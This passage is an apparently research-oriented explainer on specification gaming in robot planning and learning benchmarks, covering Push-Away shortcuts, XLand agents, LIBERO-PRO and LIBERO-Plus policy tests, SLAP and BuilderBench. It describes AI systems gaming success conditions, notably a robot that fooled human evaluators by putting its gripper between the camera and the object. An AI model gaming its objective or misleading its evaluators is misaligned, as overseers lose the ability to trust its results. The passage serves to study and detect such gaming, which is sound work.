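One safeguard is to test the condition on solutions that should pass. Ghugare and colleagues solved most of the BuilderBench tasks by hand, using the same actions as the agents. For Push-Away, a designer could build a ramp in the simulator and check that the target block passes after sliding down it. A clause requiring the block to touch only the floor might fail this check, because the block could stop against the foot of the ramp.

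| Clause or dimension | Cheat it stops | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block higher than (K − 1)h | Building a tower with too few blocks | The threshold depends on the number and size of the blocks |
| No contact with the arm | Holding the block up | Rules out tasks that require holding |
| Success lasts two seconds | Throwing or dropping the block | Rules out brief successes, such as a launched block |
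| Target not linked to anything | Fixing the block to a plank | Rejects solutions in which the target should stay attached |
| Book farther than the arm plus one rod | Using a single rod | Fails silently if someone changes the arm or the rods |
| Only five blocks are heavy enough | Loading fewer blocks | Makes even the shortest bucket plan long and hard to find |
| Gripper must end at its own target | Holding a cube in place | Rules out structures that need the gripper's support |
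| Depth ignored in negative goals | Lifting an object to make it "disappear" | Gives little credit for moving an object to a higher place |

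## Finding out how a task was actually solved

A success rate doesn't show how a task was solved, because a shortcut and the intended solution each count as one success. Suppose a planner solves Push-Away in 60 of 100 runs, always with a ramp. After a change to the search, it solves the task in 90 of 100 runs, 50 by fixing the block to the plank and 40 with a ramp. The success rate has risen by half, but the number of runs solved with a ramp has fallen by a third.

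*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that the AI company DeepMind trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with a very large number of games. In one test, an agent earned reward as long as a sphere was neither in its grip nor touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. An earlier version of the agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while the sphere was in the air. A later version threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often by wedging it against a wall. The researchers' list of test tasks records only whether the agent ever earned any reward, so both versions count as successes.

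Designers can learn more by checking the records of finished runs. Other checks take more work because designers have to change the scene and run the task again.

### Replaying the plan

The easiest check is to read the planner's list of macro-actions and run it again in the simulator. Push-Away's physics is deterministic, so repeating the actions from the same starting state should give the same result. A plan that uses a ramp includes placements for the cubes, the plank and the target, while a shortcut plan may contain only one placement, next to a cube.

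A list of steps can be misleading if some of them don't matter. A plan that stacks the cubes, leans the plank against them and then drops the ball beside the stack looks like a ramp plan. To find out which steps matter, a designer can delete one step, replay the rest and check whether the target still ends up beyond r. If it does, the designer leaves that step out and tries deleting the next one. In this example, only the drop would remain. Later steps usually still work after a deletion because each placement specifies an exact position.

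A replay also gives the designer exact data, at any moment, on the target's position, which objects are touching and which are linked. This data is more reliable than a video, which shows the scene from one side.

### A grasp that fooled the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward that explained their choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

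e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A clip whose total is 2 points higher should win about 88 percent of the time. The policy was trained to maximize the predicted reward while people continued to judge new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it moved its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so evaluators could judge depth.

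More human judgments based on the same camera view would probably not have helped. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, which allows for occasional slips. But a misleading camera angle gives everyone the same wrong impression. A second camera would have exposed the problem, as would a sensor reading showing whether the gripper was touching the object.

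Nothing pushes the block planner toward misleading videos in the same way, because its search does not depend on what anyone thinks of them. A video can still mislead by accident because of the camera angle. A block on the floor looks much like one held in the air when seen from directly above, and a block just within the arm's reach may seem to be beyond it when seen from the side.

### Sorting many solutions

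To find out how common each route is, a designer needs many runs and a rule for sorting them. For Push-Away, the rule could use the simulator's data from the moments before and after the target crosses the distance r:

- If the target is linked to another object, the run counts as a plank shortcut.
- If the target came down a tilted plank that rests on the cubes, it counts as a ramp.
- If the target never touched the plank, it counts as a drop, a throw or a push.
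- A person watches all the remaining runs.

Sorting plans by whether they use the plank would be simpler but would put ramps and plank shortcuts in the same group. The runs left for a person matter most when a task is new, because an automatic rule covers only the routes its designer has already thought of.

### The missing counts in the 2020 study

Curtis and colleagues inspected the solutions their planner found. They published annotated examples for three of the tasks and a video of representative solutions, but they described Push-Away only in words. With the high-friction block, the planner "sometimes" fixed the block to the plank, and after they disabled linking, ramp building "robustly emerged". They do not report how many runs ended in each type of solution.

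"Sometimes" could mean one run in ten or nine in ten. Readers therefore can't tell whether the planner used the plank shortcut more often than the ramp, whether the choice of novelty measure affected how often each appeared, or how much difference disabling linking made. The video can't answer these questions, because the researchers chose what to show.

They also don't state how many runs they inspected. If it was six, the number they used to compare speeds, even exact counts would leave a lot of uncertainty. Three plank shortcuts in six runs would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. If all six runs ended in ramps, the true share of other solutions could still be as high as 39 percent, because

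(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05.

It would take about 60 ramps in a row to bring that limit down to 5 percent. A shortcut can also fail to appear in a small number of runs. One that occurs in 10 percent of runs has a 53 percent chance of not appearing in six runs.

These gaps don't affect the finding that the shortcuts exist, since a single plank solution is enough to show that the task allowed that shortcut. They matter more for the claim that the final redesign worked reliably. Curtis and colleagues released their code, so another team could run the task a few hundred times and sort the results.

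### Short plans and random search

A very short plan suggests a shortcut. If both cubes start on the floor, the intended ramp takes at least three placements, one each for the upper cube, the plank and the target, so a plan with fewer must have solved the task another way. A long plan doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the planner doesn't remove unnecessary steps. A run that ends after surprisingly few tries is also worth replaying, though it may just have been lucky.

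Designers can also run a search that picks actions at random and check which solutions it finds. If one try in 20 produces a successful drop, as in the invented calculation earlier, 100 random tries have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one. Curtis and colleagues compared their planner's speed with that of a random search but did not report which solutions the random search found.

In XLand, a similar check decided which tasks the agents trained on. The researchers ran ten episodes of each newly generated task with random actions and rejected the task if they scored too well. One example threshold was 5 points on a scale from 0 to 900. However, ten episodes are likely to catch only common shortcuts. If random actions find a shortcut in one episode out of 20, ten episodes will miss it about 60 percent of the time. Random actions are also unlikely to find a shortcut that takes several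 exact steps, such as fixing a block to a plank and then turning the plank outward.

### Did the XLand agents plan their ramps?

Some XLand agents built ramps, and readers of the research disagreed about how much of this was luck. The researchers tested the agents on hand-written tasks that were not used in training. In one task, an agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor. No ramp led up to it, a situation that could not occur in the training worlds.

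The agent moved around the scene, then started throwing objects. After roughly five seconds, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. Its internal estimate of future reward rose sharply once the frozen slab and the pyramid were both in view, and the researchers suggest that the agent understood it had found a solution. They are less certain about the throwing, which they think could have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of disturbing the scene when the agent had no better option.

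DeepMind's 2021 announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, mentions "glimpses of tool use" and shows the same agents reaching the pyramid in several ways. DeepMind adds that such behaviors often look accidental but occur consistently.

In a forum question titled *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a user pointed out an apparent contradiction. According to the researchers' table, the agents never earned any reward on Tool Use Climb 1, a hand-written task that requires using objects to reach a higher floor, but the videos show them doing what seems to be the same thing. The user asked whether the videos were cherry-picked and later wondered whether the table contained a typo. Another user cited a passage in the paper saying that agents failed when they had to build several ramps to climb several floors, and guessed that the agents could sometimes build one ramp,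 but not several.

This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the table, because the description of Tool Use Climb 1 mentions only one higher floor. The text and the table are also hard to reconcile for another group of tasks. The text describes agents falling into a gap they were supposed to bridge and getting trapped there, while the table shows some reward for one gap and none for a bigger one. Since the table records only whether an agent ever earned reward, one lucky success would look the same as success in every episode.

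If the agents relied on luck, we would expect them to fail at tasks with several ramps, as they did. If throwing objects around produced a usable ramp in 20 percent of episodes, it would produce two in about 4 percent and three in less than 1 percent. But an agent that could plan only one ramp would also fail. A more informative test would compare the agents with a control that throws the same objects equally often in random directions. The researchers could also count how often an agent freezes a slab that leads nowhere.

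The published episode is consistent with a mixture of luck and skill. The agent seems to have landed the slab in a useful place by trial and error, but chance is a less likely explanation for how it then froze the slab and walked up it. In another episode, an agent had to put a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds, happened on a correct arrangement and then left them alone, although it could not observe its reward. A commenter in the forum discussion *DeepMind generally capable agents emerge from open ended* argued that moving things around until something works sounds simple but is hard for such agents to learn to do in the right situations.

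Curtis and colleagues' planner also works by trial and error, but its failed attempts do not appear in the plan it returns. A viewer who sees only the replay may therefore overestimate the planner's foresight.

### Taking objects away

Records of finished runs don't always show what a solution depended on. A designer can test this by removing an object that the intended solution needs. For example, if the robot is meant to use a plank as a ramp to get an out-of-reach target, but still gets it without the plank, it did not need a ramp.

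When the designer removes the plank, a planner searches again, so the result applies to the task and not to any particular plan. If the planner succeeds, the task can be solved without the plank, but the earlier plan may still have used a ramp. If it fails, it may have run out of tries. A failure also wouldn't prove that the earlier plan used a ramp, because the plank shortcut needs the plank too. The designer could distinguish the ramp from the shortcut by removing the cubes, which the ramp needs and the shortcut probably doesn't.

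A trained network's input includes the position of every object, so a network trained with a plank in the scene can't run without the plank's position. The designer can get around this by leaving the plank in the simulation but putting it far out of reach.

The routes should also respond differently to changes in the physics. The table lists predictions based on how each route works. Curtis and colleagues report no tests of this kind.

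| Change | Ball dropped beside a cube | Block fixed to the plank | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the plank | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Remove both cubes | Probably fails | Probably works | Fails |
| Increase the target's friction | May fail | Works | May fail |
| Release the target from lower down | Often fails | Works | Usually works |

### Changing friction, height and time step

The drop depends on the ball's speed, which increases with the height of release. A ball that falls 10 cm reaches about 1.4 metres per second, and one that falls 2.5 cm reaches half that speed. When the ball hits the edge of a cube, part of this speed turns into horizontal motion. If the ball escapes only when released from a narrow range of heights, the solution depends on a lucky bounce.

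Failure after a change in friction is harder to interpret, because the intended ramp solution can fail too. On a 30-degree ramp, a block starts to slide only if its coefficient of friction is below about 0.58. The plank shortcut would hardly be affected, since the link holds the block rigidly whatever the friction. In a test that varied only friction, the shortcut would therefore look more robust than the ramp. Such a test can identify solutions that depend on a particular friction value, but not which solution the designers intended.

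Changing the time step tests whether a solution depends on an error in the simulation. A physics simulator advances in small time steps and calculates contacts at each one. At 240 steps per second, a ball moving at 1.4 metres per second travels almost 6 mm between steps. It can end up slightly inside a cube before the simulator detects the contact, and the correction may push the two apart too hard. If a plan works at 240 steps per second but fails at 480 and 960, it may depend on such an error.

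A single failed replay is weak evidence, because a tiny change can alter which way a ball bounces off an edge. Better evidence comes from replaying the plan many times at each setting, with small random shifts in the starting positions, and comparing the success rates. A solution that works under all these changes may still fail on a real robot if the simulator models friction or contact wrongly at every setting.

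### Robot policies in altered scenes

Researchers now run similar tests on policies that control robot arms. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many policies succeed more than 90 percent of the time on LIBERO, a common benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. However, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from very small differences in where the objects start.

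In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such policies find the object or repeat a memorized movement. In one task, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the spot where it usually stood and closed on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. The arm also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

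Removing an object is more informative with a policy than with a planner, because a policy does not search for a new plan after the change. A grasp at an empty spot therefore shows directly that the movement did not depend on seeing the bottle. However, Zhou and colleagues present these cases as qualitative examples, without counts.

The tests covered three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. When the object was moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 still succeeded some of the time up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time and the other two scored zero.

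Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies with seven types of change. The results for four of the policies, as success rates in percent, show how much the effects differ:

| Policy | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
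| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

These drops do not all indicate shortcuts. A policy that uses its camera may fail when the camera moves, because the same object now appears in a different part of the image. Failure when the target moves is better evidence that a policy has memorized positions, especially if it still performs well when extra objects are added. Several of the ten policies showed this pattern.

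Fei and colleagues looked more closely at whether policies use the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell relatively little when they reworded it, which could mean that the model processed the new wording correctly or that it did not use the text. When they left the instruction empty, the success rate barely changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell substantially only on the group with the longest tasks. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the policies still tended to move toward the original object. OpenVLA-OFT's movements had mostly depended on the scene rather than the instruction.

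The researchers also replaced the camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black, so the policies did need visual input. When only the outside camera was black, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded between 43 and 67 percent of the time. Lighting changes affect the wrist camera's close-up view less, which helps explain why they had little effect on some policies.

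Newer policies do much better on altered scenes. In 2025, the best of the ten policies tested on the 10,030 tasks of the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark scored 69.6 percent overall. Fei and colleagues raised the score to 79.5 percent by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful examples from varied scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for a newer policy, compared with 98.2 percent on the original tasks, although large rearrangements of the scene and changes of viewpoint remain difficult.

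*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another benchmark, compares each policy's performance in altered scenes with its own performance in the unaltered scene. This makes it easier to distinguish sensitivity to a change from low overall skill. In the table above, OpenVLA keeps 41 percent of its original success rate when objects are added or moved, and OpenVLA-OFT keeps 79 percent.

A policy can score high on altered tasks while relying on a shortcut if none of the changes would make the shortcut fail. The newer policy in *ΔWAM* succeeds on 91.2 percent of the tasks with reworded instructions. But rewording leaves the goal the same, so a policy that ignored the instruction would do as well on those tasks as on the originals. To find out whether a policy uses the instruction, researchers have to ask for a different object in the same scene.

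## Deciding whether an unexpected solution is a fault

Once a designer knows how a planner solved a task, they have to decide whether to keep the solution. The answer depends on which of these descriptions fits:

- The route gives the designer what they wanted, by a better method than the one they had in mind. They should keep it.
- The route meets the success condition but defeats its purpose. They should change the task.
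- The route works only because of an error in the simulator. They should correct the simulator and discard the result.

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at one end and the flipped brick from the Lego experiment at the other. AlphaGo's move surprised human experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol, while the program in the Lego experiment flipped the brick instead of stacking it. They also describe a simulated robot that had to learn to walk, but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They know of no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

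Designers can test for simulator errors, for example by changing the time step, so these errors look like the easiest case. But Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption rather than the bug. The designer of the walking robot made a false assumption about the simulated physics, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For instance, a program that directs real traffic might exploit a security hole in the routing system if its designers never considered that there could be one.

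The link action does not fit neatly into any of the three descriptions. A real arm could not join objects without glue or a clamp, but Curtis and colleagues programmed the action on purpose, so it is not an error. A designer who rejected the held-out block as unphysical would also have to reject the joined rods in the bookshelf task.

### The ball and the block under two purposes

If the purpose of Push-Away is simply to get the object out of the arm's reach, dropping the ball is a better solution than a ramp. It takes one placement, and the arm can't get the ball back. The designer might still worry about where the ball rolls, or whether it bounces the right way every time.

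The block on the end of the plank is harder to judge because "out of reach" doesn't specify why the block should be moved there. The arm can't touch the block, but if it can still reach the plank, it can turn the plank back and bring the block with it. This doesn't matter if the purpose is to pass the block to a person standing beyond r. Using the plank might even be better, since the block arrives at a known position instead of sliding across the floor. But if the purpose is to keep the robot away from the block, perhaps because the block is fragile, the solution fails.

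If the purpose is to test whether a planner can invent a ramp, both solutions defeat the test, but not equally. The drop involves no construction. The plank solution takes at least two macro-actions, fixing the block and turning the plank, and it uses the plank to extend the arm's range. Curtis and colleagues describe the two joined rods in the bookshelf task as a simple tool that the robot must discover. By that standard, the plank with a block on its end is also a tool, and this solution should arguably pass a test of whether a planner can invent tools in general.

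### Is it specification gaming?

Whether either solution counts as specification gaming depends on what outcome Curtis and colleagues intended. They call the drop a "rather trivial solution", and they changed the task twice to remove the alternatives to a ramp, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had been satisfied with any way of getting out of reach.

On the other hand, a ramp is a method of reaching an outcome, and the published task description accepts the dropped ball as a solution. One way to separate outcome from method is to ask whether the designer would accept a photograph of the final scene. The designer of Push-Away would accept a photograph of a ball lying beyond r, but the designer of the Lego task would not accept one of an upside-down brick on the table.

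By this standard, the dropped ball is not specification gaming. The planner met the task's requirements, but the task was too easy to demonstrate what the researchers wanted to show. The held-out block is closer to gaming, because a designer who saw it hanging from the end of a plank might well object that the robot had not pushed it away.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who develop learning algorithms can see gaming as a good sign, because the program has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. It is still a problem for someone who wants a stack of Lego. Curtis and colleagues show both attitudes in their paragraph about Push-Away. They present the two shortcuts as examples of their planner's unexpected solutions, and then explain how they got rid of them.

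But the ramp case shows a limit to this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues write that a loophole is unimportant when the goal is to find out whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks. Curtis and colleagues had that goal, but the loophole mattered to them because it made the task easy. A loophole is good evidence of ability only if it is hard to find. A random search would probably find the drop too, so the drop is weak evidence of the planner's ability. The plank solution is somewhat stronger evidence because it needs two suitable actions in the right order.

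Whether or not a shortcut counts as a fault, Krakovna and colleagues attribute it to the task specification rather than the algorithm. They add that precise specifications become more important as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

### Training robots to find quicker routes

In *SLAP*, Liu, Li and Eysenbach (2025) deliberately trained simulated robots to find unexpected routes. They started with a conventional task planner, which combines ready-made skills such as picking up and placing a block. The planner describes a scene as an abstract state, a short list of facts such as "block B is on block C" and "the gripper is holding block A". Each skill leads from one abstract state to another.

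Their method, SLAP, looks for quicker connections between these states. (Liu and colleagues call the new connections shortcuts, but without implying that anything is wrong with them.) It works as follows:

1. The planner builds a graph for each of ten training tasks. The nodes are abstract states, and the connections between them are the ready-made skills.
2. SLAP lists pairs of abstract states that no single skill connects.
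3. For each pair, the robot starts in one state and moves at random. In the three 3D environments it gets 100 attempts of up to 300 time steps each. If fewer than five attempts reach the other state, SLAP discards the pair.
4. For each remaining pair, reinforcement learning trains a policy to get from one state to the other. The reward is −1 per time step, so a movement that takes 20 steps scores −20 and beats one that takes 50.
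5. On a new task, the planner adds the learned policies to its graph, drops any that fail in simulation, and picks the path with the fewest time steps.

The random attempts resemble the check used in XLand to reject tasks that were too easy. SLAP instead uses them to keep the connections that random movement sometimes makes, because a policy needs a few early successes to learn from.

SLAP gets its name from the Obstacle Tower environment, where a robot arm has to put a block on a spot occupied by a tower of three blocks. The conventional planner moves the three obstacles one at a time and then places the target block. With SLAP, the arm picks up the target block first, knocks the tower aside while holding the block, and then puts the block down in the cleared space.

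| Environment | Task | Typical learned movement | Steps without SLAP | Steps with SLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 2D | Put a block where another block is in the way | Push the obstacle aside with the held block | 25.9 | 17.6 | 32% |
| Obstacle Tower | Put a block where a tower stands | Slap the tower aside | 245.8 | 79.2 | 68% |
| Cluttered Drawer | Take a block out of a tightly packed drawer | Wiggle the open fingers to make room | 352.1 | 165.8 | 53% |
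| Cleanup Table | Put three toys and a wiper in a bin | Sweep the toys into the bin with the wiper | 431.8 | 115.2 | 73% |

Liu and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of over 50 percent. That is true of the three 3D environments and of the average, but not of Obstacle 2D. The conventional planner and SLAP both solved every test task.

The slap also worked better with incomplete information. In one variant of Obstacle Tower, the planner had no information about the tower's top block. The conventional planner tried to grasp the block underneath and got stuck, succeeding 2 percent of the time, while SLAP succeeded 78 percent of the time. SLAP's plans also stayed short when the researchers doubled the blocks' mass and friction, so the slap does not seem to depend on one particular simulator setting. Liu and colleagues did not test it on a real robot.

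### What the fewest time steps leave out

In Obstacle Tower, the goal covers only the target block. The conventional planner sometimes leaves the other blocks in a new stack, whereas SLAP consistently leaves them scattered across the table. Liu and colleagues explain that only the scattered arrangement lets the planner use the slap. They describe SLAP's ability to choose whichever acceptable end state is quickest to reach as an advantage.

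The slap saves 167 steps but scatters three blocks, so whether it is an advantage depends on who has to tidy up. The conventional plan moves four blocks in about 246 steps, or roughly 61 per block. At that rate, stacking the three scattered blocks would take about 3 × 61 = 183 steps. On this rough estimate, slapping the tower and then stacking the blocks would take longer than moving them carefully in the first place.

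A designer who wants a tidy table can add it to the goal, and the planner will then count the steps needed for tidying. In one test, Liu and colleagues asked for a tower of blocks to be restacked in reverse order. SLAP knocked the tower down and rebuilt it from the scattered blocks. Across randomly chosen new goals, its plans were still shorter on average than the conventional planner's.

Other problems are harder to express as facts about the final scene. The step count is the same whether the arm nudges the tower or hits it hard, whether the tower is made of wooden blocks or wine glasses, and whether or not a person's hand is beside it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SLAP's movements can be less predictable than those of a conventional planner, and they leave safety constraints to future work.

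The objective also leaves out planning time. In the drawer task, SLAP planned for 275 seconds, compared with 66 for the conventional planner, and saved about 175 steps. It therefore saves time overall only if each step takes more than about 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues consider steps that long realistic for many robots, and they note that the conventional planner used a search aid that SLAP did not yet have.

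The slap is a better method if the blocks are sturdy and it doesn't matter where they land. If other objects are on the table, the same plan could defeat the designer's purpose, even though it would satisfy the goal just as well.

### When the odd route is the correct one

A designer who treats every unusual solution as a fault risks removing the only one that works. Several tasks in BuilderBench, the block-building benchmark, have no obvious solution, and agents fail them because the approaches they try aren't unusual enough.

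In tests published in 2026, Ghugare and colleagues gave the tasks to three language models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models received a written description of the scene and could use ready-made commands such as pick and place. Each model ran in two agent designs. In the chain-of-thought design, the model wrote out its reasoning before every action and had one episode to solve the task. In the Reflexion design, it had three episodes and kept notes on what went wrong.

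The Reflexion agents solved more than 90 percent of the easy tasks, which mostly require placing blocks in a sensible order. On the 27 hard tasks, almost every agent scored zero. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with Reflexion, solved two. Ghugare and colleagues report one exception to the zeros in the paper's text but two in a caption, so another agent may also have solved one. They ran each agent only once per task because of the cost, so any single result could be luck, though the overall pattern is much less likely to be.

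In the T-block, one of the hard tasks, the two upper cubes tip off unless the agent rotates the bottom one. In its first episode, Claude Opus 4.6 tried three times to place a cube directly on the unrotated base, and the cube fell each time. The model then wrote in its notes that the two upper cubes might steady each other. By the third episode, it had settled for holding one upper cube in place with the gripper, which put two of the three cubes at their targets. Its final notes list "wedging, angling" as possible but unlikely ways to place all three, although rotating the base is a kind of angling.

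A search that doesn't favour sensible-looking arrangements might do better here. If the base is rotated by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, its top extends 2/cos θ centimetres from the middle in the direction of each upper cube. The centre of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle, so a margin of at least 3 mm requires θ to be about 30 degrees or more. By symmetry, any angle from 30 to 60 degrees works, which is about a third of all possible orientations. Curtis and colleagues' planner chooses an orientation every time it places an object, so it would probably try a suitable one early on, although it would still have to place both upper cubes accurately.

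Ghugare and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 also failed the mid-air task, in which the agent has to lift two stacked cubes together to targets 6 and 10 cm above the ground. After the first episode, the model wrote in its notes that an invisible base might be holding up the targets, although the cubes had already come to rest on the ground where such a base should have been. In the last episode, the model left one cube on the ground and put the other on top of it, which filled only the lower target.

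Holding both cubes looks like a cheat, and a designer who had seen only the gripper's final position could easily have judged it a fault.

Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a lack of exploration, because the agents kept choosing whatever seemed most likely to work immediately. They also consider the explanation that language models have trouble picturing a scene from written coordinates. They think this is partly fair, but point out that the models solved easy tasks with up to nine cubes.

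These results are for models available in March 2026. In 2025, Ghugare and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only for written plans for five of the tasks, including the T-block, and none of the plans was correct. BuilderBench has a public leaderboard, but there seem to be no published results for newer models as of early December 2026.

Researchers have since tested newer models on other robot tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises for five episodes per task, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation in a test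 based on real workplace jobs, such as making milk tea and coffee. Neither benchmark shows whether a current model would think of rotating the base of the T-block. A model with the right plan for making coffee could still fail because it controls the arm poorly.

### Questions for the decision

A designer who has found an unexpected solution can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the solution depend on an error in the simulator? If so, the result doesn't count. The designer should also ask which assumption was false, and whether it could be false for a real robot.
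2. Would a photograph of the final scene satisfy the person who wanted the task done? If not, the success condition is wrong.
3. Does the result last once the robot stops or moves on to something else? A block on the end of a plank may come back when the arm next moves the plank.
4. What was a success supposed to prove? It helps to write this down before the first run, for example as "the planner can invent a ramp" or "the planner can invent a tool". If the solution doesn't support the claim, the task needs to change, even if the solution itself is good.
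5. What did the solution cost that the objective doesn't count? Possible costs include damage, mess, planning time and risk to people nearby.
6. Would the same solution be acceptable with other objects? If a slap is fine for wooden blocks but not for glasses, the designer has to restrict where the robot may use it.
7. Would the designer accept the solution if a colleague had suggested it? If it passes all the other questions and the only objection is that nobody expected it, they should keep it.

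## Changing the objects: from a rolling ball to a high-friction block

Curtis and colleagues wanted the robot to use a ramp, but a dropped ball could reach the goal without one. Their first fix replaced the ball with a high-friction block and kept the success condition and available actions the same. A sliding block stops much sooner than a rolling ball, so a lucky drop no longer carries it far. But the block also has to slide down the ramp, so the same friction makes the intended solution harder.

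The sizes, heights and friction values in the calculations below are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

### How a fall turns into sideways motion

Suppose the ball falls 0.2 m before it touches the edge of a cube. Its speed at that moment is

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.2) ≈ 1.98 m/s.

The edge pushes the ball along the line from the point of contact to the ball's centre. If this line is tilted 45 degrees from the vertical and the contact has no friction or bounce, the push cancels the part of the velocity that points into the edge. The ball then moves diagonally down and away from the cube at 1.98 × cos 45° ≈ 1.40 m/s. The horizontal part of this velocity is 1.40 × cos 45° ≈ 0.99 m/s, half the speed of the fall.

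For a line tilted by an angle θ, the horizontal speed is v sin θ cos θ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. The speed falls off slowly on either side, and the ball still gets about 0.64 m/s at 20 or 70 degrees. If the ball has a radius of 3 cm, angles between 20 and 70 degrees correspond to drops in which its centre passes 1 to 2.8 cm outside the edge. A planner that tries many placements near the cubes could fairly easily land in this range by chance, since it is almost 2 cm wide.

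On the floor, rolling resistance slows the ball. If it acts like a force of 1 percent of the ball's weight (a coefficient c of 0.01), the ball travels

d = v² / (2cg) = 0.99² / (2 × 0.01 × 9.81) ≈ 5 m.

This overestimates the distance a little, because a ball that lands without spin skids at first and loses two sevenths of its speed before it rolls without slipping. The skid would cut the distance to about 2.5 m, still well beyond the reach of an ordinary robot arm.

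### Why the block stops

A block that starts across the floor at the same 0.99 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, stops after

0.99² / (2 × 0.8 × 9.81) ≈ 0.06 m,

or about 6 cm. Friction at the edge of the cube would reduce the distance further. In the 45-degree example, it could take away up to 80 percent of the sideways speed before the block reached the floor, and the block would then slide only a few millimetres. It might still tumble off the cube and end up a block's width away.

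Changing the shape matters more than changing the friction. Sliding friction slows surfaces that rub against each other, but a ball that rolls without slipping does not rub against the floor, so a rubber ball would roll away about as well as a polished one. Curtis and colleagues changed both properties at once, so their result does not show whether a block with ordinary friction would have been enough.

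Even 6 cm can be enough if the arm releases the block close to the boundary. The success condition uses the arm's fully extended length r, but an arm mounted above the floor cannot touch the floor that far out. With an 80 cm arm whose shoulder is 30 cm above the floor, the gripper reaches the floor up to

√(80² − 30²) ≈ 74 cm

from the base. A block at that distance needs to travel only 6 cm more. When choosing the friction, a designer should compare the sliding distance with this gap rather than with the full reach.

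### What the friction does to the ramp

A block starts to slide down a ramp only if the tangent of the ramp's angle is greater than the friction coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.8, the ramp has to be steeper than 38.7 degrees.

Steeper ramps work, but without much to spare. On a ramp at 45 degrees, the block accelerates at

g (sin 45° − 0.8 × cos 45°) ≈ 1.39 m/s².

After sliding 0.5 m, the block leaves the ramp at √(2 × 1.39 × 0.5) ≈ 1.2 m/s. If it loses no speed where the ramp meets the floor, it slides about 9 cm across the floor. If it keeps only the horizontal part of its velocity, it slides about 4 cm.

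The ramp therefore has to end near the edge of the arm's reach, or beyond it. The arm can place it there because it doesn't have to hold the plank by its far end. But a ramp in a convenient spot near the base, which would have worked for a ball, doesn't work for the block.

The next table repeats the calculation for other friction values. The second column is calculated assuming a sideways speed of 0.99 m/s for every block, and the last column assuming no loss at the foot of the ramp.

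| Friction coefficient | Slide after the drop | Ramp must be steeper than | Slide after a 0.5 m ramp at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 cm | 5.7° | 318 cm |
| 0.3 | 17 cm | 16.7° | 82 cm |
| 0.5 | 10 cm | 26.6° | 35 cm |
| 0.8 | 6 cm | 38.7° | 9 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 45° | The block does not move |

Raising the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8 shortens the block's slide by 11 cm after a drop but by 73 cm after the ramp. In this example, a block with moderate friction would be better because it would make the drop unreliable from most places in the scene and still allow many different ramps.

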